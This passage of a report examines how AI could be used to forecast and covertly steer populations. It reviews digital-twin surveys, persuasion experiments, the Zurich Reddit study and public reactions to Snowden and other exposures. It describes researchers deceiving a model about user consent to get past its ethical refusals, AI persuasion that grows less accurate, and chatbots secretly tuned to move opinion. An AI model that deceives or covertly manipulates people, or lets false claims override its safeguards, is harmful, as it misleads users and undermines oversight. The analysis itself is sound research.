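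On the abortion question, the twins predicted the overall majority almost exactly but missed everyone who wanted a total ban. People with the most extreme views are probably also the most likely to march or organise, so a government that covertly used twins to predict unrest would learn least about the people it was looking for.

Errors were larger for some groups than others, averaging 16 points for Republicans and 15 for Black adults. An earlier test by Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, had found a similar pattern. FlowingData (2025) quotes errors from that test of 4 to 23 points on Trump's approval and voting intentions for Congress, and up to 15 points among Black respondents on disapproval of Trump. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, adding people's real voting histories and their views on tariffs improved the model's predictions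 on some questions and worsened them on others.

Results also depended on the model. GPT-5.1 made Americans look more extreme than they were, while Claude made them look more moderate. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists questions on which at least one of the two came within 5 points of the real survey result, including whether immigration officers may cover their faces. Claude was off by 21 points on that question, so GPT-5.1 must have been the one that came close. Without a real survey for comparison, a sponsor could not have known which model to trust.

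A sponsor that only wants national totals may see a smaller error than Pew's 12 points. Pew acknowledges that asking a model directly for an overall percentage is generally more accurate than adding up simulated individuals. It used twins to see where the errors came from.

Surveys of real people also disagree with one another. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* covers work by a team from the London School of Economics and Electric Twin, a company that sells simulations. The team asked people on several online survey platforms the same questions, using the same quotas, and the voting estimates differed by 10 to 20 points. A 12-point error looks less bad when the comparison is a cheap online panel rather than Pew's randomly selected one. But a sponsor can learn something new by questioning a panel again after a shock, whereas a model can only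 repeat old patterns unless it gets fresh data.

### Predicting individuals

Predictions about individuals are much weaker. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with digital twins, each built from one person's answers to over 500 earlier questions. The comparison spanned 19 studies and 164 outcomes, such as whether people intended to share misinformation. The average correlation between twin and person was 0.20, which means the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people on a typical outcome. They were only modestly more accurate than the same model with no personal information.

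An earlier study seems to conflict with this. Its researchers interviewed over 1,000 people for two hours each and built twins from the interviews. The twins scored 85% on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. To calculate that score, the researchers divided the twins' accuracy by the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again. If people repeated 80% of their answers, a twin that matched 68% of their answers would score 85%.

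Many of those matches could be easy to get, because guessing the most common answer is often right. Guessing this way doesn't raise the correlation, which measures whether the twin captures how one person differs from another. A police force deciding whom to arrest would need to predict those differences.

Simulated people also make decisions differently from real ones. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), digital twins given judgement tasks behaved more like the perfectly rational agents of economic theory than like people. The researchers suggest this may be because training models to give correct and helpful answers suppresses the intuitive mistakes people make.

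Planners who want to steer people need to know what causes their opinions, and synthetic data can mislead them about this. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested seven chains of influence, in which one attitude might affect a second and the second a third. It found no detectable effect along any of them in data from real people, but a significant effect along four in synthetic data. A planner who relied on the synthetic data to choose which attitude to target could pick one that has no effect on the opinion they want to change.

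### What the vendors claim

Aaru, a New York start-up, claims much better results. *No people, no problem* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that Aaru had asked thousands of chatbots how they would vote in a Democratic congressional primary and come within 371 votes of the result. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Aaru had also simulated New York City's mayoral primary, using data such as card purchases and food-delivery orders, and come within 2,000 votes. The *Fortune* article puts turnout at nearly 2 million. That fits the November 2025 general election but is almost twice the figure for that year's Democratic primary, so it isn't clear which contest Aaru simulated.

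An accurate election forecast is weak evidence of skill unless we also know about the forecaster's misses. If a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, which is ordinary for a poll, about one forecast in ten will land within 0.4 points of the result. A company that forecasts ten elections can therefore expect about one such success to advertise. A fair test would require the company to publish all its forecasts before the votes.

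Simile, another start-up, has better academic credentials because its founders are Stanford researchers, including Joon Sung Park, who led the study with the two-hour interviews. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, announced that the polling company Gallup had partnered with Simile and was independently validating its method. The partnership shows that Gallup takes the idea seriously, but it doesn't show whether the method works.

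Readers can also mistake simulations for polls. According to The Straits Times' *It’s called ‘silicon sampling’ and it’s going to ruin public opinion polling*, Axios reported that a majority of people trusted their doctors and nurses, then had to clarify that the figure came from an Aaru simulation. That seems to have been an honest mistake, but someone trying to steer opinion could publish an invented majority on purpose.

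### When a party can use simulated voters

Even an inaccurate simulation may be useful for some jobs. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) consider when political parties could use simulations instead of focus groups (small moderated discussions among voters). Their criteria are what the party wants to learn, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how firmly the simulation is based on data about real voters. The paper is conceptual and does not test accuracy.

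Novelli and colleagues argue that a party always needs real people to study how people form political views by talking to one another. Simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and suppress minority opinions. A simulation can help a party decide which drafts of a message to test. A weakly grounded tool is acceptable for low-risk internal work, but a party should not launch an important message without trying it on real voters. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports a similar conclusion from researchers at Prolific, who compared simulations with 996 Americans. Prolific recruits people for online studies, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

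A steering campaign also compares drafts in each cycle. A covert operator might worry less than a political party about a bad message, because the public would not know whom to blame. Novelli and colleagues also warn that factions could run simulations until they get the answer they want. A secret programme with no outside reviewers would be especially prone to this.

### How far AI conversation moves opinions

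Tests of AI persuasion have produced clearer results than tests of prediction. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 British adults, each of whom talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The paper measured the effect as the difference in average final opinion between people the model tried to persuade and a control group. An effect of 10 points therefore means that average agreement was 10 points higher than in the control group, not that 10% of people changed sides.

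GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written. Telling models to use facts and evidence raised their persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Emotional and moral strategies were less effective, and some worked worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. The researchers gave models a person's initial opinion and reasons, and also trained models on data that included age, gender and party. No method added more than 1 point. This weakens the case for psychological targeting, although the study did not test the detailed personality profiles that Cambridge Analytica advertised.

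Training a model to choose persuasive replies helped much more. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change a person's opinion most. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the effect of one version of GPT-4o. Anyone can run a model of that size on a laptop, where no provider can see what it writes.

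The most persuasive settings also tended to make models less accurate. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to persuade with information, 62% of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But falsehoods did not seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

### AI against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people to compare AI with skilled human persuaders. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

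| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI probably won because it could write more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and true and false claims were about equally associated with a change of opinion.

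The researchers also tested behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. Donations are much better evidence than survey answers, but people find it easy to give away a pound they have just received.

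Most of the effect on opinions faded. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the later experiments, the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered about their political views, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, though the decline is too large for that to matter much.

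### From paid participants to a population

A 13-point effect in an experiment does not mean that an operator could move a country by 13 points. The participants had volunteered for a study and received about £12 an hour, and the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. Most people who receive a political message from a stranger will ignore it. For a rough estimate of the effect on a whole population, multiply the effect per conversation by the share of people who have one:

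population shift = share reached × average effect among those reached

If 2% of adults had such a conversation, average opinion would move by about 0.26 points at first. Months later, the remaining shift would be about 0.04 points. This assumes that the people an operator reaches are as persuadable as the volunteers and that nobody argues the other side. In an election, opponents would also be campaigning, possibly with the same models.

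Limited reach also helps explain why real campaigns have had poor results. The Internet Research Agency's Twitter posts, for example, reached mainly a small minority of users, and better arguments would not have influenced people who never saw them.

Experimental effects can matter even when they are small, because a slight shift can decide a close election, especially if operators concentrate on a few districts. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so a company that secretly adjusted its chatbot's answers, or a government that made it do so, would already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. If they did, the effect of a single conversation would understate what a chatbot could do over several years.

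### Whether knowing the source helps

Exposure could protect people if they discounted a message once they knew its source. The evidence suggests that they mostly don't when the source is an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the text and others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinions by about 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

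The 2026 experiments support this indirectly. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The slowed-down AI seemed more human to them than the fast one, yet it persuaded them less. Disguising an AI as a person may therefore get it into places where people would not welcome a chatbot, but the disguise doesn't seem to make its arguments more convincing.

Information about the sponsor seems to matter more. In *State Media Warning Labels Can Counteract the Effects of Foreign Misinformation*, Nassetta and Gross (2020) showed Americans a video from RT, a Russian state broadcaster. A label stating that the Russian government funded the channel reduced the video's effect, but only when the label was too prominent to miss. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) studied an attack advertisement from a group with an uninformative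 name. Participants were more supportive of the attacked candidate if they learned who had paid for the advertisement.

The difference makes sense, because a sponsor's name suggests a motive, whereas an AI label doesn't identify who wants the reader to believe the message. But these experiments are better evidence about warning labels than about later exposure, because in all of them people learned the source at about the time they saw the message. Readers of persona accounts usually find out months or years later, if at all, and by then may not remember which of their opinions those accounts influenced.

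### Facebook's test of emotional contagion

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds without telling them. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in 2014 in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For some users, the company hid a share of friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others it hid a share of those with negative words. For control groups, it hid posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

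People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000. Users wrote about 180 words each on average that week, so the difference was roughly one word for every five or six people. The standardised effect was at most 0.02, or a fiftieth of the normal spread between people. The paper argued that even tiny effects matter on a network of Facebook's size. Such effects do add up to many words across the network, but the study did not show that anyone felt noticeably worse. Counting words is also a crude way to measure mood, since "not happy" contains a positive word.

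Facebook's own researchers disclosed the experiment by publishing it in a scientific journal more than two years after it ended. There is no sign that any user had noticed, and probably none could have, because people don't know which posts they have missed. The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Many readers disagreed, and the story became an international scandal within weeks.

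Kramer apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused, and the journal published an expression of concern about consent. Cornell University, where the other two researchers had worked, said its ethics board had not reviewed the experiment because Facebook had run it and the academics had only used the results. In October 2014 Facebook announced stricter internal review of its research. No regulator fined the company for the study, and it kept testing changes to the feed, a normal part of its business. The reaction changed how Facebook approved research and gave other companies a reason not to publish theirs, but it was a weak constraint by the test of what a programme does a year later.

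### The University of Zurich's comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to commenters who change their view. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, but the team posted more than 1,700 of them from accounts posing as ordinary people, including a male rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

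For some comments, a second model read the target's posting history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The researchers falsely told that model that the users had given informed consent, so it did not need to consider ethics or privacy. A provider that relies on its model to refuse such work therefore has to allow for customers who lie to it.

According to the team's draft paper, personalised comments earned deltas 18% of the time and generic AI comments 17%, compared with 3% for ordinary users. The small gain from personalisation is consistent with the larger British experiments. The comparison with humans is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign human and AI comments to the same posts, and ordinary users often write only a quick remark. The forum also attracts people willing to change their minds. Still, these were unpaid people in a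 real discussion, which partly answers the objection that AI persuades only paid participants.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators informed users on 26 April and complained to the university. The university's ethics committee had earlier called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The exposure led the researchers to agree not to publish their results.

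The researchers wrote in their draft that no user of the forum had ever raised the concern that AI might have written the comments, though Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company had detected many of the fake accounts. The researchers themselves told the moderators what the accounts were for, which an intelligence agency would have no reason to do.

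## Surveys and natural experiments: how the public reacts

People who learn of a covert programme may tell a pollster they are angry, and some also change their behaviour. The two reactions can differ a great deal, because giving up a website or refusing a vaccine has consequences for the person, while giving an angry answer does not. Surveys measure only what people say, so researchers mostly study behaviour through natural experiments, in which an event they did not arrange changes the situation of many people at once.

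The simplest kind compares behaviour before and after a disclosure. Its weakness is that anything else that happened around the same time can look like an effect of the news. A stronger kind also uses a group that the news affected less:

effect = (change in the more affected group) − (change in the less affected group)

The subtraction removes influences that act equally on both groups. Unlike the simulated populations in *IO Factory*, the groups are not copies of each other, so researchers must assume both would have changed in the same way if the news had never come out.

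### What Americans said after Snowden

Newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents in June 2013. Besides PRISM, the documents revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk and searching traffic on the internet's main cables under a programme called Upstream.

In Pew Research Center surveys, Americans' approval of the government's collection of phone and internet data fell from 50% in July 2013 to 40% in January 2014. Disapproval rose from 44% to 53%.

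Pew also asked people about their habits in a survey published in 2015, and Strategic Study India (2016) reprinted the main figures. About 87% of adults had heard of the Snowden stories. Of those, a third said they had changed how they used the internet or phone, 14% said they were talking face to face more often, and 13% said they avoided certain terms online. That means about three in ten of all adults reported changing something, and about one in nine reported avoiding certain terms.

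Pew surveyed only 475 people, and nobody checked their answers against their behaviour. People may exaggerate their precautions to seem careful, and those most worried about surveillance may refuse to take part.

Public curiosity faded faster than disapproval. Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA* used Google Trends, which scores how often people search for a term on a scale of 0 to 100. Interest in the NSA rose sharply after the first stories and soon began to fall. By the time of the article the score was 19, still about twice its level before the leak.

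### Google searches

Alex Marthews, a privacy campaigner, and Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, used the same service to look for a change in behaviour. According to the abstract on The Living Library, they followed 282 search terms in 11 countries and had people rate how sensitive each term was. Many terms came from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Marthews and Tucker then compared searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government against searches for other terms.

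Searches for the risky terms fell after June 2013, by between about 5% and 10% according to drafts of the paper. People in other countries also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "escorts", but Americans did not, according to Priceonomics. The difference may be because Americans were mainly worried about the police and foreigners about privacy in general, but the study could not show anyone's reasons.

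Some reports greatly overstated the result. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) objected to the claim that Americans had "stopped searching on forbidden words", when the searches had decreased only slightly. The dip also lasted just a few months, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*. The statistician Alan Salzberg pointed out in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) that, in a later version of the paper, the effect shrank and lost statistical significance once Marthews and Tucker adjusted for more variables.

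### Wikipedia traffic

Penney, a legal scholar, reported a much larger effect in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched the terrorism terms on the Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Readers opened them 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. He also asked 415 internet users how sensitive the topics were.

Average monthly views were about 19% lower after June 2013 than before. That comparison ignores any trend that was already under way, so Penney fitted one straight line to the months before the leak and another to the months after it:

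views = a + b × (month) + c × (1 after the leak, 0 before) + d × (months since the leak)

Here b is the monthly trend before June 2013, c is the sudden jump or drop in that month, and d is the change in the trend. Penney left out the article on Hamas, which had drawn huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza. For the other 47 articles, c was a drop of 693,617 views, or 24%. The trend changed from a rise of 41,421 views a month to a fall of 26,092.

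He ran the same test on other groups of articles:

| Articles | Estimated drop in June 2013 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | 24% | Yes |
| 30 of the most privacy-sensitive | 26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies | 19% | No |
| Infrastructure | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

Penney himself concluded that a general decline might account for up to 15 of the 24 points. The figure for security agencies is also a problem for him, because correcting for the way each month's traffic resembles the last reduced it to 7%, while the drop for the most sensitive articles stayed at 25%. The extra fall in sensitive reading was therefore 7 points before the correction and 18 after it, although many people quote the result as a single number.

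The study became evidence in a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, brought against the NSA. Penney testified for the foundation, and the Justice Department hired Salzberg to answer him. Salzberg mainly objected that views of the sensitive articles had peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before Snowden's leaks became public.

Two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon on 15 April, and two days later a fertiliser plant in Texas that held a large stock of ammonium nitrate blew up. The four articles that Penney's raters found most sensitive were on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate. Many people would have looked up these subjects in April and lost interest by June.

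In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, Penney (2019) replaced April's 138,363 views of the ammonium nitrate article with 49,316, the average for March and May, and still found a fall in June. Salzberg replied that the April figure was genuine, so removing it had created a false peak in May. Penney also tested models in which the break came in March, April or May, and concluded that June fitted best. But all of these models assume a single break, and Salzberg argued that traffic had risen and fallen for several reasons, including the summer holidays.

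Penney had also counted only desktop views, as The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) noted. According to Salzberg, mobile phones' share of Wikipedia views grew from 12% to 32% during the study. If people had read the articles equally often throughout, that shift alone would have cut desktop views by about 23%. The shift was gradual, so it can't explain a sudden drop in June, but it could explain much of the downward trend that Penney took as a sign of a lasting effect. Salzberg made a rough adjustment for mobile views and found that the articles had at least as many readers in 2015 and 2016 as in 2012 to 2014.

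Both experts were working for one side in a lawsuit. Salzberg has the stronger argument about how long the effect lasted. Penney's headline figure of 25% to 30% is probably too high, but a smaller, temporary fall remains plausible because the Google study also found one.

### The British unit that nobody investigated

Snowden's files also described an influence programme run by the Joint Threat Research Intelligence Group (JTRIG), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. In February 2014 NBC News and The Intercept published JTRIG's training slides, which covered ways to discredit people online, such as writing a blog post that claims to be by one of their victims. The Intercept later published a catalogue of JTRIG's tools, including one to change the results of online polls. JTRIG described most of the tools as operational, but the catalogue did not show when anyone had used them,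 or on whom.

Parliament did very little about JTRIG in public. Its Intelligence and Security Committee responded to Snowden's disclosures with an inquiry into interception and privacy, which reported in March 2015, but no committee appears to have published an inquiry into JTRIG itself. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gave the agencies a clearer legal basis for bulk interception and hacking, and required judges to approve many of their warrants. It did not set rules specifically for online persuasion.

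The main polls on Snowden were about monitoring, so there is little evidence of what the British public thought of JTRIG. GCHQ said its work was lawful and gave no details. In 2023 the National Cyber Force, which GCHQ runs jointly with the Ministry of Defence, openly described a "doctrine of cognitive effect", meaning operations designed to change adversaries' perceptions and behaviour. British officials had become more willing to discuss such work, and there is no sign that the leak made them give it up.

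### Facebook after March 2018

When Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data became a scandal in March 2018, many people called on users to delete their accounts. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans at the end of April, about a quarter of Facebook's users said they were using it less or had left, another quarter said they were using it more, and half said their use had not changed. In a Pew survey that summer, 42% of users said they had taken a break of at least several weeks in the past year, and 26% said they had deleted the app from their phones. That year included many months before the scandal.

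Facebook's quarterly reports show little change in its daily users in the United States and Canada, with 184 million at the end of 2017, 185 million in each of the next three quarters, and 186 million at the end of 2018. In Europe the number fell from 282 million to 278 million and then recovered. Facebook attributed the European dip to new data protection rules, which took effect in May.

Counting daily users can hide a decline in use, because someone who visits for a minute counts as much as someone who stays for an hour. The Guardian reported in 2019 that the analytics company Mixpanel had measured a fall of almost 20% in likes, shares and posts on Facebook since April 2018. But people were also moving to Instagram, which Facebook owned, so it is hard to know how much of the fall came from anger.

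The people who stayed on Facebook had a lot to lose by leaving. In an experiment in late 2018, the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues found that a typical user wanted about $100 to give up the site for four weeks. Someone could resent what had happened and still need Facebook to keep in touch with friends. Cambridge Analytica's clients did not depend on the company in this way, which helps to explain why the scandal closed it but left Facebook with as many users as before.

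### Pakistan after the CIA's vaccination ruse

In July 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination drive as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. Shakil Afridi, a Pakistani doctor, had run the drive in Abbottabad to try to get DNA from the children in bin Laden's compound. The Taliban had been telling parents for years that vaccination was a foreign plot, and the CIA's scheme gave them a real example.

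*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) used a government household survey to compare vaccination among children born before and after the disclosure, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute. They also compared districts by how strongly voters supported Islamist parties, because they expected parents in areas of high support to be more likely to believe the Taliban. Comparing districts would remove the effect of anything that reduced vaccination equally across the country, such as a national shortage.

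Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to districts at the 10th. These are percentages of the original rate, so a district that had vaccinated 60% of its children would end up at between 37% and 46%. An earlier version of the paper gives a fall of 12% to 20%, mostly because Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann were then reporting the effect of one standard deviation in Islamist support, which is a smaller gap between districts. The decline was larger for girls than for boys, according to Medical Xpress (2021).

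The method cannot separate the effect of the disclosure from the effect of the Taliban's use of it. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann stress that groups with a reason to spread mistrust can magnify the effect of such news. Militants also banned polio vaccination in parts of the north-west in 2012 and murdered vaccinators. Where this kept health workers away, children could have missed vaccines that their parents still trusted. The comparison also leaves out any loss of trust that was equal across Pakistan, so the total harm may have been greater than the estimate.

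The Pentagon's later campaign against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines could do harm while still secret, but in Pakistan exposure of the programme caused much of the damage, which fell on children who had nothing to do with bin Laden. The harm there was far more serious than the trouble Chilean pollsters had after Camelot, but the mechanism is similar. People who discover that one doctor or researcher was a front have good reason to be wary of the next. A journalist who keeps such a programme secret protects the agency that abused people's trust, and may leave it free to do so again. Publishing the story with clear evidence that the real vaccines are safe may reduce the harm, but health workers would need to be ready when it appears.

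### What people say about AI

Surveys on AI mostly cover uses that people know of or can imagine, so they may not reliably predict how the public would react to a secret programme. In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 Americans about AI in several areas of life. Half were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and 10% were more excited than concerned, but 61% thought AI should play at least a small part in identifying criminal suspects. Many people who worry about AI evidently accept some surveillance when they approve of the purpose.

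They are less comfortable with not knowing what is real. In the same survey, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or an AI had made a picture, video or text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. The labelling experiments suggest that telling people who or what made a message would not make it much less persuasive. People may still want to know, because they object to being deceived even when it makes no difference to their opinion.

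National averages can also hide the concerns of the people with most to fear. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, published a survey of 3,513 UK adults in March 2025. Police use of facial recognition worried 39% of the public, but 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents. A government could point to majority support for a system while the groups it watched most closely objected to it. In the same survey, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier.

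### How anger becomes a constraint

Anger at the NSA showed up in polls for months, but its measurable effects on what people read and searched for were small or brief. Even if those effects had lasted, the anger would have been a weak constraint on the NSA, because the agency does not collect less when someone stops looking up dirty bombs. To constrain it, the public had to act through organisations that could change the law or the technology.

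Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in June 2015, two years after the press first reported it. An appeals court had already ruled the programme unlawful, and the law behind it was due to expire, so its supporters could not preserve it by delaying a vote. The change was binding because the phone companies kept the records and the NSA needed a court's approval to search them. PRISM and Upstream, which officially target foreigners abroad, survived, and Congress renewed the law behind them in 2018 and 2024.

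The courts did not stop Upstream either. Wikimedia sued in March 2015, and the case closed in February 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*. Wikimedia argued that it had the right to sue because it had lost readers and had to pay for encryption. Although Snowden had made the programme public, the court dismissed the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets, according to Midpage, a legal research site. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, and a lawyer for the foundation said the justices had "let secrecy prevail", in a statement on RNA News.

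Encryption may have done more to protect users. In 2015 Wikimedia began encrypting all traffic to its sites by default, which made it harder for anyone tapping a cable to see which article someone was reading. Internet companies took similar steps after 2013. This protection continues even after users forget why it was needed.

The CIA also changed its rules after the Pakistani scandal, but under pressure from Americans, and Pakistan's government had no say in the change. In January 2013 the deans of a dozen American schools of public health wrote to President Obama to protest against the ruse. That August the CIA's director ordered the agency to make no operational use of vaccination programmes, and in May 2014 the White House told the deans about it. The CIA can still use other kinds of cover, and outsiders cannot check whether it obeys the order. By the time of the order, a Pakistani tribal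 court had sentenced Afridi to 33 years in prison, officially for helping militants.

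## Would the same constraints bind AI systems?

When exposure did change a covert programme, it was usually because someone refused to give the sponsor something it needed. Congress refused money, for example, and Cambridge Analytica's clients refused further business. An AI system that forecasts or influences a population needs less from other people, so some of these refusals would have less effect. But it may also need another company's model, which Camelot did not.

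### An insider who objects

Galtung could expose Camelot because he knew its purpose, had SORO's papers and was free to show them to colleagues. Automation leaves fewer people able to do this, which lowers the risk of a leak under Grimes's formula, and those who remain may also know less. An interviewer on Camelot would have met the people under study and heard their questions, whereas an engineer who maintains a forecasting system may see only codes and probabilities and never learn which agency reads them.

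Insiders who do understand the system have to consider what will happen to them if they speak out. Legislators have begun to protect AI workers, but mainly with accidents and weapons in mind.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives special protection from punishment to staff at developers of the largest models who report certain dangers, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to act if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of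 certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

A scheme to forecast protests or run persona accounts would almost never qualify. An engineer who discovered one would have to rely on an older rule, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who tell a public body or a superior about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal, but doesn't help if the programme is lawful.

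The EU's protection is wider. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, former staff and people who learned of a breach while being recruited, which is how Galtung learned about Camelot. They can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or at once if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. But the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and an insider has no breach of the AI Act to report if the Act does not apply to the programme.

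Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 and still pending, would cover more Americans than SB 53 does. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could go to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or their own managers. A separate protection for American intelligence staff covers complaints to an inspector general or the intelligence committees, but not to a newspaper. Neither Snowden nor whoever leaked GoLaxy's papers used such a channel.

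### Local cooperation and fieldwork

Nutini needed Chilean academics to make research in Chile possible, and he exposed Camelot by asking them for help. The CIA also needed local help, from a Pakistani doctor. A present-day sponsor can often do without such help by collecting posts, buying commercial data or using a model to simulate the population. GoLaxy obtained Taiwanese household records, and its files contain no indication that it sent interviewers to Taiwan.

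Doing without local people makes forecasts less accurate. Pew's digital twins, for example, missed the fall in Trump's approval rating in early 2026. A sponsor who wants to anticipate an uprising needs information from the country that is more recent than the model's training data, such as phone records, food prices or real interviews. Whoever holds this information could withhold it or disclose the request. But a data broker who sells the same file to many customers has less reason to ask questions than an academic invited to join a project.

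The State Department's review system after Camelot, which refused six of 284 studies, also depended on fieldwork, because foreign travel or contact with foreigners could trigger a review. Analysts who simulated a foreign population from an office in Virginia would do neither, so their proposal might never be reviewed under a similar system.

### A host government with leverage

Chile could not cancel Camelot, but the outcry there helped the State Department and its ambassadors gain more say over research abroad. This influence mattered because researchers had to travel. A government can't expel a model running in another country as it could an anthropologist, and it may not know that anyone is simulating its citizens.

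The EU may have leverage over AI companies. Under the AI Act, a company that uses a prohibited practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also applies to suppliers and users outside the EU if someone uses the system's output inside it. Few model providers could easily give up the European market, but Chile or the Philippines would have much less leverage over them. Small countries that once controlled access to their territory now depend more on the goodwill of platforms, or on larger countries whose rules happen to protect them too.

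### A legislature that controls the money

Congress could defund Total Information Awareness because the programme had a name, an office and a place in the budget. An AI forecasting project may have none of these. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into work across the department. Analysts with access to such general-purpose AI could start a forecasting project without asking Congress for anything.

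The computing could also be very cheap. Suppose a sponsor puts 100 questions to 10,000 simulated people in each of five countries, which makes 5 million answers. Models charge by the token, a fragment of a word. If each answer uses 2,000 tokens, counting the description of the person, and the price is $2 per million tokens, then

cost = 5,000,000 × 2,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $20,000

Running the survey every month would cost $240,000 a year. Real prices vary, and this figure excludes salaries and data, but Camelot would have cost millions even in 1960s dollars. A state that trains its own large model spends far more. Legislators can see that spending, but the budget would probably describe the model as a general tool.

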